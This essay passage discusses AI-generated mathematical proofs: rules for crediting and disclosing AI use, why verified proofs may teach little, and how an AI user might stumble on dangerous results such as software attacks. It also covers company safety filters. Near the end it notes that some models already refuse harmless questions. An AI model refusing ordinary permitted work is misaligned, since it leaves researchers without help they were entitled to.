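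Alper and colleagues want each paper to include a section on the tools and computing resources used. They would credit only people, not AI systems, and hold the human authors responsible for every argument and citation. Because models often fail to cite the work they draw on, authors should make a special effort to find it, and say so in the paper if they can't. The First Proof referees, for example, found correct solutions that did not properly credit earlier work. Companies may announce results in press releases and blog posts, but these should not replace peer review.

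Someone in Price's position could easily disclose the model and the prompt, but would find it much harder to take responsibility for a proof they couldn't follow. The Leiden Declaration welcomes newcomers from outside mathematics, but under its rules an amateur would usually need a co-author who understood the proof, or at least a computer check and an expert's help with the citations. That seems fair to readers, although it gives established mathematicians some control over which amateurs can publish.

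Alper and colleagues also want authors to be able to keep their papers out of training data, and want governments to pay for public computing. These proposals address problems that better citations can't solve. If a model has learned from thousands of papers, even an honest user may be unable to tell which of them supplied a particular idea.

### What a correct proof teaches

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems* that mathematicians were learning little from the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster also called the paper on his own Euler result "AI slop" and apologised for it, saying that outside pressure had forced him to publish before he could make the argument readable.

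A proof that nobody understands still has some value, because people can stop trying to prove the opposite and can use the theorem in other proofs. But mathematicians usually want to know why something is true. Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding a fact means making it fit in your brain so that you could work it out again. For example, he knows without a calculator that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. Unlike a calculator's answer, that reason applies to every pair of odd numbers.

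Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check Claude's counterexample but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), the physicist Rikab Gambhir describes OpenAI's October collection as about 700 "highly obscure barely-readable facts that *might* be true".

Price's case is the best argument against this view. According to Physics World, the proof is less than a page long, and Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book containing the most elegant proof of every theorem. Lichtman was impressed by the idea rather than the writing, since he and Tao had to rewrite the proof before others could easily use it.

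People have built on other AI proofs too. Will Sawin built on the unit-distance disproof, and two outside mathematicians built on the November result on matrix multiplication. They had to understand at least part of each proof to see how else they could use it.

A short proof is easier to understand than a long one, which helps explain why Price's result was useful so quickly. OpenAI told Buckmaster that the Navier–Stokes proof ran to about 100 pages, and two weeks was hardly enough time to absorb it. Lean can confirm such a proof long before people know what to learn from it. François Charton of the company AxiomMath hopes that AI will also translate Lean proofs back into sketches that mathematicians can read. If it does this well, the gap between proving a theorem and understanding it may be temporary.

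### Results that are dangerous to publish

Some accidental discoveries are dangerous. Around 2000, Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The virus does not infect people, but the scientists worried that others could misuse the method. They debated whether to publish it, and did so in 2001.

An AI user could face the same decision with far less preparation. Someone might ask for a faster way to solve a number puzzle and receive a method that breaks a common form of encryption. This is still mostly a prediction. The Anthropic engineers had no security training when they obtained working attacks on software, but they were looking for flaws. Their case still shows that a person can get a dangerous result without the skill to produce it.

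A dangerous result, such as a working attack on software, can be easy to confirm but hard to handle safely. The attack works whether or not the user understands it, and anyone who reads about it can use it until somebody fixes the flaw. Following the usual advice to post a candidate solution with its full transcript would be harmful. Telling the software's maintainers privately and waiting for a fix is safer, though the fix may take a long time. For a dangerous result in biology or mathematics, there may be no maintainer to tell.

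AI companies restrict some requests to reduce these risks. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using their models to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or to break into computer systems without permission. In 2025 both companies also introduced automatic filters that look for signs of work on biological weapons in conversations with their most capable models.

These rules are better suited to stopping people with bad intentions than to preventing accidents. A person who stumbles on a dangerous result may have asked a harmless question, so a filter would have to detect the danger in the answer, which is difficult if the danger is new. A stricter filter would catch more of these answers, but it would also block more ordinary research, and some models already refuse harmless questions.
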